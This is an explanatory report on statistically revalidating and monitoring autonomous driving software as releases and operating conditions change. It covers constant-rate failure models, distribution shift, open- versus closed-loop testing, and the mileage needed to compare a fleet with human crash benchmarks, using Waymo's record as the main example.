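# Revalidating and monitoring autonomous driving systems as their software and operating conditions change

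## What is being validated, and what can change

An autonomous driving system is the software and hardware that drive a vehicle without a human driver. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, reported more than 200 million miles without a human driver in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Validation means establishing that a system meets a safety target, which a developer has to do before putting it on public roads. After that, new software arrives every few weeks or months, and the weather, traffic and streets change as well. Revalidation means establishing again, after a change, that the system meets its target. Monitoring means watching the system in service for signs that it no longer does. Both use fairly simple statistics, and most of the difficulty is in the assumptions behind them.

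### The driving system and its releases

Engineers usually divide driving into four jobs. Perception turns sensor signals into a description of the surroundings, including things like cyclists and red lights. Prediction estimates what other road users will do over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and speed, together called a trajectory, and control turns the trajectory into steering, braking and acceleration. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a current system with a similar structure. Its software combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), predicts how others will behave and generates trajectories. A separate validation layer then checks those trajectories.

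The boundaries between the jobs have blurred. Early systems used separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights, and Waymo has since moved to fewer, larger models. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi go further, using single neural networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). The internal design matters less than one might expect for the statistics in this field, because they depend only on whether the whole system has a crash in a given mile.

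A release is one fixed version of the driving software, as installed on the fleet. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) explain in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* that Waymo's safety review approves, at discrete points in time, a specified configuration of software and hardware for a particular vehicle platform and use. Recall filings with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also identify software by release. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers Waymo software older than the release of 7 November 2024. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which concerns vehicles driving past stopped school buses, covers software from the release of 20 August 2025 up to, but not including, that of 5 November 2025.

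Releases are frequent because the developer keeps learning from the fleet. Waymo describes a loop in which an automated critic flags poor driving in the fleet's logs, engineers generate better alternatives as training data, and the retrained software goes through simulation and then a safety review before it reaches the road. Refinements for the quirks of a new city also arrive through "regular software releases", according to Waymo (quoted in Tech Brew, 2025). After very heavy fog caused trouble in one San Francisco neighbourhood, Waymo (2023) tested the scene on a release that came out shortly afterwards and found that the new software could handle it. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says that safety-relevant software updates, brand new areas and new vehicle platforms call for a fresh readiness analysis.

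### Where the system may drive, and where it does

The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the developer has approved the system to drive. It works as a boundary. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, notes that a safety claim tied to such a domain covers only what lies inside it, and that a vehicle which finds itself outside should bring itself to a safe state, for instance by stopping when it is safe to do so. (Both the noticing and the stopping can fail.)

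The operational profile gives the share of driving in each kind of condition, which the boundary alone does not show. Favarò and colleagues give the example of a release approved for rain up to a certain intensity in two cities. The domain is the same in both, but one city may get far more of that rain, so the risk differs. The profile can also change within a single city. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider one system on one road network across the seasons. In their illustration, adverse situations make up 14 per cent of what the vehicle meets in autumn and winter but 9 per cent in spring and summer. They conclude that a description of operating conditions has to be a probability distribution over situations, because a list of possible situations leaves out how often the vehicle meets each one.

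The failure rate is the expected number of events of a stated kind per mile. It can vary more than a hundredfold depending on which kind of event is counted. For human drivers in the United States in 2013, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* gives 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

### The constant-rate model

The usual model treats driving as a long series of coin tosses, one per mile, with a coin that very rarely comes up "failure". Every mile has the same probability p of containing a failure, and what happens in one mile has no bearing on any other. Statisticians call this a Bernoulli process, and for rare events it is practically the same thing as a Poisson process. Three results follow:

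- n miles produce n × p failures on average;
- the natural estimate of p, after x failures in n miles, is x/n;
- the chance of driving n miles with no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very nearly e^(−np).

A fleet that averages one failure per million miles has a 37 per cent chance of driving a million miles without a failure, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence of a lower failure rate.

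The model in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explicitly assumes a "finalised" version of the vehicle in unchanging conditions. Real test fleets have neither. Zhao and colleagues partly defend the assumption by arguing that a simple, stable safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, might largely determine the overall failure rate, so that the rate stays roughly constant while the learned parts change. But they call this a first approximation, and they drop it when a component is thoroughly retrained or the vehicle moves to another country. In those cases they give the vehicle one unknown failure rate before the change and another after it.

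The independence assumption is also a problem, because consecutive miles usually share conditions such as wet roads, and every car in the fleet runs the same software, with the same blind spots. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that three driverless Waymo vehicles drove into one construction zone on 5 November 2026, which should not be counted as three independent events. Popov, who uses the model, calls the random choice of miles "clearly simplistic" and suggests following the vehicle's path from one condition to the next instead, though he also cites work which finds that the simplification does little harm to the mathematics. Where failures do cluster, a million miles provide less information than a million independent miles would, so a calculation that ignores the clustering will produce error bars that are too narrow.

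### Two meanings of confidence

Suppose that a release has driven 3 million miles without a failure. If its true rate were one per million miles or worse, so clean a run would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of happening, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. A statistician of the classical school therefore reports 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one per million. (For deaths the same sum runs to 275 million failure-free miles.)

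The 5 per cent is the probability that a bad release would pass the test. It does not follow that the rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below one per million. As Kalra and Paddock point out, once the data are in, the true rate either lies inside the calculated range or it doesn't. The 95 per cent is how often the procedure would give a correct range if someone repeated the exercise many times.

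A Bayesian probability does apply to the release itself, but it requires a prior, meaning a statement of how likely the various failure rates seemed before the test. Bayes' theorem then combines the prior with the data. For simplicity, suppose that the rate can only be 0.1 per million miles (a good release) or 1 per million miles (a bad one). After the 3 million clean miles, an assessor who initially thought the two equally likely will put the probability of a good release at 94 per cent. An assessor who initially gave a good release only one chance in ten will put it at 62 per cent after the same miles.

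Zhao and colleagues warn that this sensitivity is worst when failures are few or absent, as is normal for a driving system worth deploying. The Bayesian figure gives what a safety board most wants to know, which is how likely this release is to be bad, but somebody has to defend the prior. The classical figure needs no prior, but it doesn't give that probability.

### The failure rate as a weighted average

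Nothing in the constant-rate model requires all miles to be equally hard. If the vehicle draws its miles at random from a fixed mix of conditions, the overall rate is the rate in each condition multiplied by that condition's share of the miles, summed over all the conditions:

overall rate = (share₁ × rate₁) + (share₂ × rate₂) + … + (shareₖ × rateₖ)

The conditions must not overlap, and the shares must add up to one. In the invented example below, "heavy rain" covers all driving in heavy rain, and the other two rows cover the rest. The rates are in events per million miles.

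| Condition | Rate | Share in a dry season | Contribution | Share in a wet season | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City streets | 2 | 70% | 1.400 | 60% | 1.200 |
| Freeways | 0.5 | 29% | 0.145 | 30% | 0.150 |
| Heavy rain | 10 | 1% | 0.100 | 10% | 1.000 |
| All driving | | 100% | 1.645 | 100% | 2.350 |

The overall rate rises by 43 per cent even though the software has not changed. If the safety target is 2 events per million miles, the system meets it in the dry season but misses it in the wet season.

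Popov points out that a developer whose target is an average can meet it by working on the conditions that make up most of the miles and giving less attention to the rare, dangerous ones. That works as long as the mix of conditions stays the same. The average can also hide a vehicle whose own mix is unusual. In one of his hypothetical examples, five cars each drive 100 miles without an accident, but one of them spends 45 of those miles in the most dangerous condition, instead of the 10 or so the assessor had expected. Its estimated risk rises despite the clean record, because the evidence about where it drives raises the estimate more than 100 accident-free miles lower it.

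### New software, a new mix, and new conditions

The formula also helps show the effect of a change. New software changes the rates, and can lower some while raising others. Suppose a new release lowers the city rate in the table from 2 to 1.8 but doubles the heavy-rain rate to 20. In the dry season the overall rate improves slightly, from 1.645 to 1.605, so a developer who tested only in those months would record an improvement. In the wet season the overall rate worsens from 2.35 to 3.23.

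When the mix of known conditions changes, the event rate in each condition stays the same, but the share of miles driven in each one changes. This is one form of distribution shift, which is a change from the earlier data in the statistical mix of situations or in how they unfold. The mix can change overnight. Kelety reports that in November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company suspended commercial freeway rides in every market that had them while continuing its city service. Removing the freeway row from the dry-season example, and keeping the other two in proportion, raises the overall rate from 1.645 to 2.11 per million miles. The fleet would have fewer events in total because it would drive fewer miles, even though its average risk per mile would be higher.

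In principle this kind of shift is easy to handle, because the developer can put the new shares into the old formula. Popov proposes doing this for a region where the fleet has hardly driven. But the result may depend heavily on the rate estimated from the least data. Heavy rain accounts for 6 per cent of the dry-season total and 43 per cent of the wet-season total, yet a developer with 100 million dry-season miles has driven only a million of them in heavy rain and should expect about ten events there. Chance alone could easily move that count by three in either direction.

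The rate inside a condition can also drift while its share stays put. City streets may still be 70 per cent of the driving after other motorists have learned that a robotaxi always yields and have begun to cut in front of it. This too is a distribution shift, but reweighting won't catch it, and in the crash counts it looks just like a worse release. (Methods for detecting shifts from fleet data have to deal with this ambiguity.)

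Conditions never seen before are harder still, because they add a row to the table with no failure rate. Popov mentions polar weather, for which data from moderate climates is no help. Flooding may be a more immediate example. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, an unoccupied Waymo vehicle encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026, and the recall covers the driving system as it was before operational changes made that same day. Even a rare condition can matter if its failure rate is high enough. If a condition accounts for one mile in a thousand, and the system fails once every thousand miles in it, the condition adds one failure per million miles to the total, which reweighting the known rows would not reveal.

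In practice, software and operating conditions often change together. Favarò and colleagues mention releases that extend the operating domain to denser fog, or from surface streets to freeways. Such a release changes the rates on the old roads and the share of driving done in each condition, and it adds a condition in which the fleet has no driverless miles.

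## Why a software change resets the statistical evidence

Changing even one function out of thousands produces a different program from the one that drove the previous release's miles. The developer would like to keep that release's safety record, but the mileage alone doesn't show how much of it applies to the new release.

### The argument

Crash-free miles are evidence about the failure rate of the software release that drove them. A new release has its own failure rate, which nobody has measured yet. Applying the old evidence to the new release requires an assumption, such as that the new release is no worse than the old one or that the change can't affect safety. Without such an assumption, the old miles provide no information about the new release, however many there are.

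In the earlier Bayesian example, 3 million clean miles raised the probability that the release was good from 50 to 94 per cent. If the developer then replaces that release, and the assessor sees no connection between the failure rates of the old and new releases, the probability that the new one is good starts at 50 per cent. It would start there even if the old release had driven 300 million clean miles.

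Everyone accepts that successive releases have something in common, but the connection is hard to quantify because the estimate has to be based on something other than the old mileage. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues observe that existing practice tends either to reuse the old evidence in full or to discard it.

The old drives still have some value as recordings. A situation that arises once every 2 million miles will have arisen about a hundred times in a 200-million-mile record, and the logs show what the road looked like each time, but not how the new software would have responded. Whether a developer can work out that response afterwards depends on which part of the software has changed.

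### Why recordings can test perception but not planning

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, set a target of one fatality per billion hours of driving. They estimated that demonstrating this rate would take about 30 billion miles. They argued that if even a single line of the planning code then changed, testing would have to start over, because nobody could know whether the change had introduced a failure that was absent from the first 30 billion miles.

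A change to the planner resets the statistical evidence because the vehicle and other drivers react to each other. Suppose the old planner held its speed while merging and the driver behind dropped back, but the new planner brakes at the same spot. In the recording, the driver behind still drops back, even though the vehicle no longer holds its speed. On the road, that driver might brake, swerve or hit the vehicle, and developers can't tell which from the recording. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that developers cannot validate a planner offline, and that any change to planning or control therefore requires new data on the same scale as the old.

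Perception is different, because a pedestrian in a stored camera image stays in the same place however the new software interprets the image. Engineers can run the new perception software on old sensor data and compare its output with correct labels. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think about 100,000 hours of driving, or about 3 million miles at 30 mph, would be enough for this. Redundant sensors account for much of the reduction in the driving required. If two independent sensing subsystems each fail in one hour out of 100,000, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Independence is a strong assumption, since fog can impair a camera and a lidar at the same time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also concede in a footnote that the vehicle's actions affect what its sensors see, but they expect that developers can get around this by artificially varying the recorded data.

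That division works for the perception component, but less well for the whole vehicle. If an update detects pedestrians earlier, the vehicle will brake earlier, and the drivers behind it will have to react. A developer who shows from recordings that the new perception is more accurate has therefore not yet shown that the vehicle is safer. And a driving system built as one neural network from sensors to steering may have no clear point at which perception can be tested separately.

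In a footnote, the Mobileye paper allows one exception for planning: a simulator that reproduces the full range of human driving, including reckless driving. The researchers consider validating such a simulator even harder than building a safe vehicle. They argue that a simulator might predict the old planner's crash rate almost perfectly and still miss a strange manoeuvre that the new planner makes once in 100 million times and that confuses human drivers into crashing.

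They make this case to support their own proposal, a formal set of driving rules that a planner can be proved to follow. The objection to statistical testing doesn't depend on whether those rules are good.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Engineers call a test on recordings open-loop. The new software proposes a trajectory for a recorded scene and an evaluator scores it, but the proposal doesn't change the rest of the recording. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle follows the proposed trajectory, so its actions affect what it sees next. Driving on a real road is closed-loop, and so is driving in a simulator with responsive traffic.

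Some tests mix simulation with recorded traffic. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark for driving software, lets the tested vehicle move freely and gives it simulated sensor data, but every other road user repeats a recorded path. The traffic is realistic but doesn't react, so a car whose driver would have braked in reality may hit the tested vehicle.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared open-loop and closed-loop results that other researchers had published for the same planners. The traditional open-loop score is the distance between the planner's proposed path and the path that the human driver took. Across seven planners, they found no significant correlation between that distance and the closed-loop driving score. UniAD had the smallest distance but the second-worst driving score, and the planner with the best driving score ranked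 fourth on distance.

Newer open-loop scores predict closed-loop performance better. The NAVSIM benchmark checks each proposed four-second path for collisions, leaving the road, lack of progress and similar faults. For the eight planners with complete data, the rank correlation between the NAVSIM score and the closed-loop score was 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. SafeDrive still fell from third place on NAVSIM to fifth in the closed-loop test. It had the best collision score on recordings, but it drove so cautiously that it lost points for slowness in the closed-loop test. The collision score alone had a correlation of only 0.45 with closed-loop performance, which weakens the case for validating safety by replay.

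Wang and colleagues suggest that small deviations also accumulate. A vehicle that ends up 20 centimetres to the left of the recorded path will make its next decision from a position that the recording doesn't contain, and the error can grow from there. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 survey of planning software, notes that a planner faces the results of its own decisions only in closed-loop tests, because open-loop tests score it in situations that the human driver got into. The survey treats replay scores as proxy evidence.

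Eight planners are a small sample, and the closed-loop tests ran in a simulator, so the results don't measure how well replay predicts crashes on roads. The planners also came from different research projects, while a developer mostly compares successive releases of a single design, which may be easier. Wang and colleagues cite earlier Waymo research in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a regular relation within one family of models as data and computing power grew, but not across different designs. Replay is therefore probably more useful for an ordinary retraining than for a new architecture.

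Closed-loop simulation introduces its own errors. In *RECAST* (2026), one planner's no-collision rate was 22 per cent or 63 per cent, depending only on how the simulator drew the other vehicles.

### How a small change can have distant effects

The argument matters more because small edits can have large, widespread effects, as they sometimes do in ordinary software. On 2 July 2019, a single bad firewall rule at the internet company Cloudflare took down a large part of the web. Engineers can still trace which functions call a changed piece of hand-written code, and for small programs they can even prove that certain faults are absent, though such proofs take a lot of effort. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, which needed some 200,000 lines of hand-written proof and 25 to 30 person-years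 of work.

The effects of a change are much harder to trace in a neural network. The network uses the same numerical weights in many different situations, so when engineers retrain it on foggy scenes, they also change the weights it uses on clear days. They also have no precise specification to check the result against. As Jackson and colleagues point out, developers use machine learning for perception because nobody can write down exactly which inputs should count as a pedestrian.

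Machine-learning researchers use the term negative flip for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's correct cases that go wrong after the update:

negative flip rate = P(new model wrong | old model right)

A hypothetical perception model classifies 95 per cent of objects correctly, and an update raises this to 96 per cent. The updated model misclassifies 2 per cent of the objects that the old model got right, which is 1.9 per cent of all objects, and corrects the old model's errors on another 2.9 per cent. Total errors fall from 5 to 4 per cent, but almost half of the remaining errors are new. If the planner coped well with the old errors and badly with the new ones, the vehicle could become more dangerous despite its more accurate perception.

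The new errors can be hard to locate. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, a 2025 paper on image classifiers, notes that they can include images that the model classified with high confidence, as well as borderline cases. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that no universal signal predicts which individual samples a language model will handle worse after an update. Neither paper tested driving software, so they don't show how often a driving release has this problem, but they suggest that it is risky to assume retraining changes only the behaviour that the engineers were working on.

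### Does every change count?

Some engineers, including Jackson and colleagues, write that code changes invalidate the statistical evidence. Chambers (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for system-safety specialists, holds that changing one line of code or one parameter in a neural network invalidates any claim based on safe operating hours. He gives the Cloudflare outage as an example.

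The logic is hard to fault if "invalidate" means that the old miles are no longer sufficient by themselves, but it goes too far if the word means that they have become worthless. For example, correcting a spelling mistake in a log message changes the code, but an engineer who can show that the driving functions never read that message has supplied the missing premise needed to keep using the old miles. Showing that the compiled driving software is identical to the old version would also supply it.

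A more moderate position is that major changes reset the record and minor ones don't. Zhao and colleagues treat a new software architecture or a thorough retraining as a major change. Switching the main sensor from cameras to radar would surely qualify too. But there's no obvious place to draw the line between major and minor changes. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all at Waymo, acknowledge in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that it is difficult to say how much modification makes a new version. The number of edited lines is a poor guide, as the firewall rule demonstrated, and a developer who sorts changes by their expected effect on safety is assuming part of what the tests were meant to establish.

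It seems better to ask which claims a change affects. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) takes this approach to simulation evidence, some of which may remain valid after retraining while other parts need reassessment. For example, a new planner is a strong reason to doubt old evidence about merging, but not old measurements of how quickly the brakes stop the vehicle on wet asphalt.

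Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defended the constant-rate calculation in the same mailing-list discussion a day before Chambers wrote. He argued that the inference is sound if neither the system nor its use changes, but agreed with the safety engineer Philip Koopman that this condition is normally not met. The calculation is still useful as a best case, because if a company's mileage is insufficient evidence even when every mile counts in full, nobody needs to determine how many of those miles an update has invalidated.

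Waymo had driven about 20 million miles when Jackson and colleagues wrote. A claim about deaths needs 275 million failure-free miles, so Waymo's record was too short to support one even if software updates are ignored. A company that reaches the required mileage has shown only that its record would be long enough if the software had never changed.

### A safety subsystem that stays the same

Zhao and colleagues partly defend the constant rate by suggesting that a simple safety subsystem might largely determine it. This defence amounts to a linking premise. It requires the subsystem to keep catching nearly all of the main software's dangerous mistakes, regardless of which mistakes the latest release makes.

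In a simplified model, the crash rate is the rate at which the planner makes dangerous mistakes multiplied by the probability that the emergency-braking subsystem fails to prevent a crash. Suppose the old planner makes 100 dangerous mistakes per million miles, mostly by following too closely, and the subsystem fails in 1 of every 100 cases. The crash rate is then one per million miles. A new planner makes only 50 dangerous mistakes per million miles, but more of them involve drifting into the next lane, where braking helps less, so the subsystem fails in 4 of every 100 cases. The crash rate doubles to two per million miles, even though the planner makes half as many mistakes and the subsystem hasn't changed.

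This is essentially why Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, called the constant rate only a first approximation. They knew of an earlier study in which accident rates had looked constant over time, but didn't think it was enough to justify the assumption. As the learned software evolves, so do the failures that the subsystem has to handle. To rely on the subsystem, a developer would have to find out what mistakes the new release makes and show that the subsystem copes with them.

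Such a subsystem is also hard to build for cars. Jackson and colleagues want a safety monitor to be simple enough to verify, to prevent collisions across a wide range of conditions, and to avoid intervening when nothing is wrong. They argue that conventional designs cannot meet all three requirements. A simple monitor that counts nearby lidar reflections will brake for snowflakes on a strict setting and miss a motorcycle on a lenient one. Software that can tell the two apart is probably too complicated to verify. A monitor that uses the vehicle's main perception software changes whenever that software does. They propose instead a monitor that only checks sensor evidence selected by the main software, and they formally verified a version for lidar. The premise can therefore hold in principle for the hazards that such a monitor covers.

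### What a pooled fleet record shows about today's software

Published fleet records combine results from many software releases. The most detailed record comes from Waymo, which voluntarily publishes the mileage outsiders need to calculate crash rates. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its vehicles had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 per cent below the benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 95 per cent below the human benchmark.

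The company says that most of its safety research pools all driverless miles to date because dividing them would weaken the statistics, and that road-safety researchers commonly group different versions of a technology. It says it uses its safety review to decide whether a release is safe enough, and the crash record to check that review later. Scanlon and colleagues warn that an all-time record does not necessarily describe the version now on the road.

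CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) reports a total of just over 127 million miles at the end of September 2025, so more than half of the June 2026 total was driven in the following nine months. Even these recent miles probably cover several software releases.

At Waymo's stated pace of over 4 million miles a week, a release that ran on the whole fleet for six weeks would collect about 24 million miles. The table shows how many crashes to expect in that time. For serious crashes, it uses a pooled rate of 0.011 per million miles because Waymo's percentages imply only about three such crashes in the whole record.

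| Kind of crash | At Waymo's pooled rate | At twice that rate | At the human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 16 | 32 | 90 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 7 | 14 | 39 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.27 | 0.53 | 5 |

If the new release had serious crashes as often as human drivers do, it would have less than a 1 per cent chance of completing the six weeks without one, so a clean record would be good evidence that it is safer than they are. But six clean weeks would hardly distinguish a release as safe as its predecessors, which would have a 77 per cent chance of a clean record, from one twice as dangerous, which would have a 59 per cent chance. For crashes causing any injury, a doubling would probably show, but an increase of a quarter, from 16 crashes to 20, could easily be due to chance.

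Pooling the miles hides such a change almost completely. If the latest 24 million miles had twice the usual rate of injury crashes, the pooled rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.73 per million miles, and the advertised reduction would fall only from 82 to 81 per cent.

The rolling windows suggested by Scanlon and colleagues help by counting only recent miles, but changes in the mix of driving can still distort the comparison. Waymo (2026) had reported more than 220 million miles through March. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) puts the number of injury crashes avoided over those miles at 707, and by June it was 841. The increase is 134 avoided crashes in roughly 51 million miles, or 2.6 per million, compared with 3.2 per million up to March. Because the percentage reduction stayed at 82, the drop probably reflects a lower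 human benchmark for the newer miles rather than a decline in the software, either because the fleet drove more in places where people crash less or because Waymo revised its method.

Independent studies tend to lag further behind. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The study covers about 50 million miles driven between 2021 and 2024. It supports Waymo's general claim, but only for software that the company has since replaced many times. The pooled figures also combine cities with very different results. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports a reduction of 76 per cent in Phoenix and 35 per cent in San Francisco.

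A pooled record can support a claim about the developer. If release after release has passed the same review and then driven well, the next one to pass probably will too. Waymo makes roughly this argument when it says that the record builds confidence in its review process. But the unit of evidence for that claim is closer to a release than to a mile. Even if a company could somehow establish that all 30 of its releases were good, the reasoning that applies to failure-free miles would let it claim with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about one release in ten is bad.

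A low crash rate does not rule out a specific new fault. Waymo's recall over stopped school buses covered software starting with the release of 20 August 2025, which suggests that update introduced the problem. The company's overall record was already far better than the human benchmark at the time.

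## The cost of testing again after each fix

A developer who can't carry over the old evidence has to collect new evidence. How much driving that takes depends on how rare the event is and how small a difference the test has to detect. A large fleet can check its rate of minor crashes in days. Checking its death rate takes most of a year, even if nobody dies during that time, and detecting a modest change in that rate would take decades.

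### Driving without a failure

Under the constant-rate model, a release with failure rate p has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of driving n miles without a failure. The developer wants that chance to be at most 5 per cent for any release that misses the target. Setting it equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives the mileage:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ ln(1/0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is tiny, and ln(20) is 2.996. The 3 becomes 4.6 for 99 per cent confidence and 0.7 for 50 per cent, a level that Kalra and Paddock note the car industry sometimes accepts for components.

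Kalra and Paddock applied this formula to 2013 rates for human drivers. Showing that an autonomous vehicle matches human drivers takes 275 million failure-free miles for deaths, 3.9 million for reported injuries, and 1.6 million for reported crashes. They calculated that a fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles.

The human death rate has since risen. Scanlon and colleagues put it at 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024, based on an early estimate of 39,345 deaths. This lowers the requirement to 250 million miles, because a higher human death rate is easier to beat. They also object that Kalra and Paddock's benchmark counts deaths, while a robotaxi company counts each of its vehicles involved in a fatal crash, whoever caused it. A collision between two cars that kills one person counts as one death but two involved vehicles.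 If there were 1.4 involved vehicles for every death, the comparable human rate would be 40 per cent higher and the requirement would drop to about 180 million miles.

Driving without a death demonstrates safety in the fewest miles, but a safe release can easily fail this test. A release with half the human death rate has only a 22 per cent chance of driving 250 million miles without a death. It would have to be about 13 times as safe as human drivers to have an 80 per cent chance. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the consumer's risk, the chance that an unsafe system passes, from the producer's risk, the chance that a good enough system fails. The 3/p rule limits the consumer's risk to 5 per cent but does not limit the producer's risk.

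### Tests that allow some failures

The developer can lower the producer's risk by allowing a few failures and driving further. At 95 per cent confidence, the 3 in the formula rises to 4.7 if the test allows one failure, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three.

In *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025) applied this kind of test to Waymo in San Francisco. Their benchmark came from human ride-hail drivers in the same city, who had one crash with a meaningful risk of injury per 85,027 miles. They doubled that distance, assuming that drivers are mainly responsible for half of their crashes. A test with no failures would then take about 510,000 miles. Waymo's driverless cars had covered 1.24 million miles in the state's records, and the researchers judged from the crash reports that Waymo had caused at most two crashes with a meaningful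 injury risk. Two failures raise the requirement to 1.07 million miles, so Waymo passes. If they had counted one more such crash, the requirement would have been 1.32 million miles and Waymo would have failed. The record also pools about two years of driving, probably under many software releases.

Kalra and Paddock also worked out a more demanding case, estimating a rate to within 20 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, this requires (1.96/0.2)² = 96 events, because the relative random error in a count is inversely proportional to the square root of the count. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 96 deaths would be expected after 8.8 billion miles of driving.

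Their other case is showing that a system is better than human drivers when it really is 20 per cent better. If r₀ is the human rate and r₁ the system's true rate, then

n = r₁ × ((1.645 + z) / (r₀ − r₁))²

The 1.645 limits the chance of a false pass to 5 per cent, and z sets the power of the test, which is the chance that it detects the improvement. Kalra and Paddock report two mileages for deaths because they use two levels of power. With z = 0, the power is 50 per cent and the test takes 5 billion miles, but it would miss a real 20 per cent improvement half the time. With z = 0.842, the power is 80 per cent and the test takes 11 billion miles. If the system were only 5 per cent better, the test would take 215 billion miles.

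| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the human rate, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

All of these figures are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly. Kalra and Paddock acknowledge that this is optimistic, since people fail to report many crashes and the rate changes from year to year. Accounting for this uncertainty would increase the number of test miles required.

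### What a fleet can measure before the next release

Today's largest fleet is far bigger than the one Kalra and Paddock imagined. The forecasting firm FutureSearch puts Waymo's driverless mileage at 6 million a week by 24 November 2026, up from about 3.9 million in the second quarter. If each release again runs on the whole fleet for six weeks, it will collect 36 million miles. That total is generous, because it assumes the release reaches every vehicle on the first day. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), Waymo began sending out a fix for the way its cars respond to police hand signals in mid-September and finished in early November.

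At 6 million miles a week, driving the failure-free mileage for reported crashes takes two days, and for injuries less than five. Everything else in the table takes longer than the six-week release cycle. Estimating the crash rate to within 20 per cent takes eight or nine weeks, and showing a 20 per cent improvement in injuries takes 27. For deaths, even the updated 250 million miles takes 42 weeks, or seven release cycles, and 11 billion takes 35 years.

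National averages are a poor guide for a robotaxi, though. Waymo's local human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles is almost five times the national rate, partly because dense cities have more crashes per mile. A release that matched Waymo's pooled record of 0.67 per million would have about a 90 per cent chance of passing a test against that benchmark that covers 1.7 million miles and allows two injury crashes. The fleet drives that far in two days. The human benchmark for crashes that cause serious injury or death is about 0.21 per million miles, so that test needs 14 million miles without such a crash, which the fleet drives in two and a half weeks.

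So a fleet of Waymo's size can show again for each release that it injures people less often than human drivers do. This is harder for smaller fleets. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla's robotaxis had reached 10 million miles by 2 December 2026, possibly including miles with a human supervisor. Even all of those miles together would be too few for the serious-injury test. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that where mileage builds up slowly, a given version may never drive enough for a rigorous analysis.

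Driving is an even slower way to check a single fix. AutoSpies describes the crash that led to the hand-signal recall. On 8 May 2026, a police officer waved a robotaxi to a stop, passing traffic then hid the officer, and the car rolled forward into a collision. If this fault caused one crash per 100 million miles, the fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without another, which takes 50 weeks, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the fix had reduced the rate. A developer can stage the scene on a test track in an afternoon to check whether the car now waits for the officer, but that wouldn't show what else the update changed.

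### Comparing a new release with the old one

If the previous release was much safer than human drivers, a new release can also be considerably worse and still beat them. Three times Waymo's pooled rate of injury crashes, for example, would still be well below the human benchmark. To catch a regression, the developer has to compare the new release with the one it replaces.

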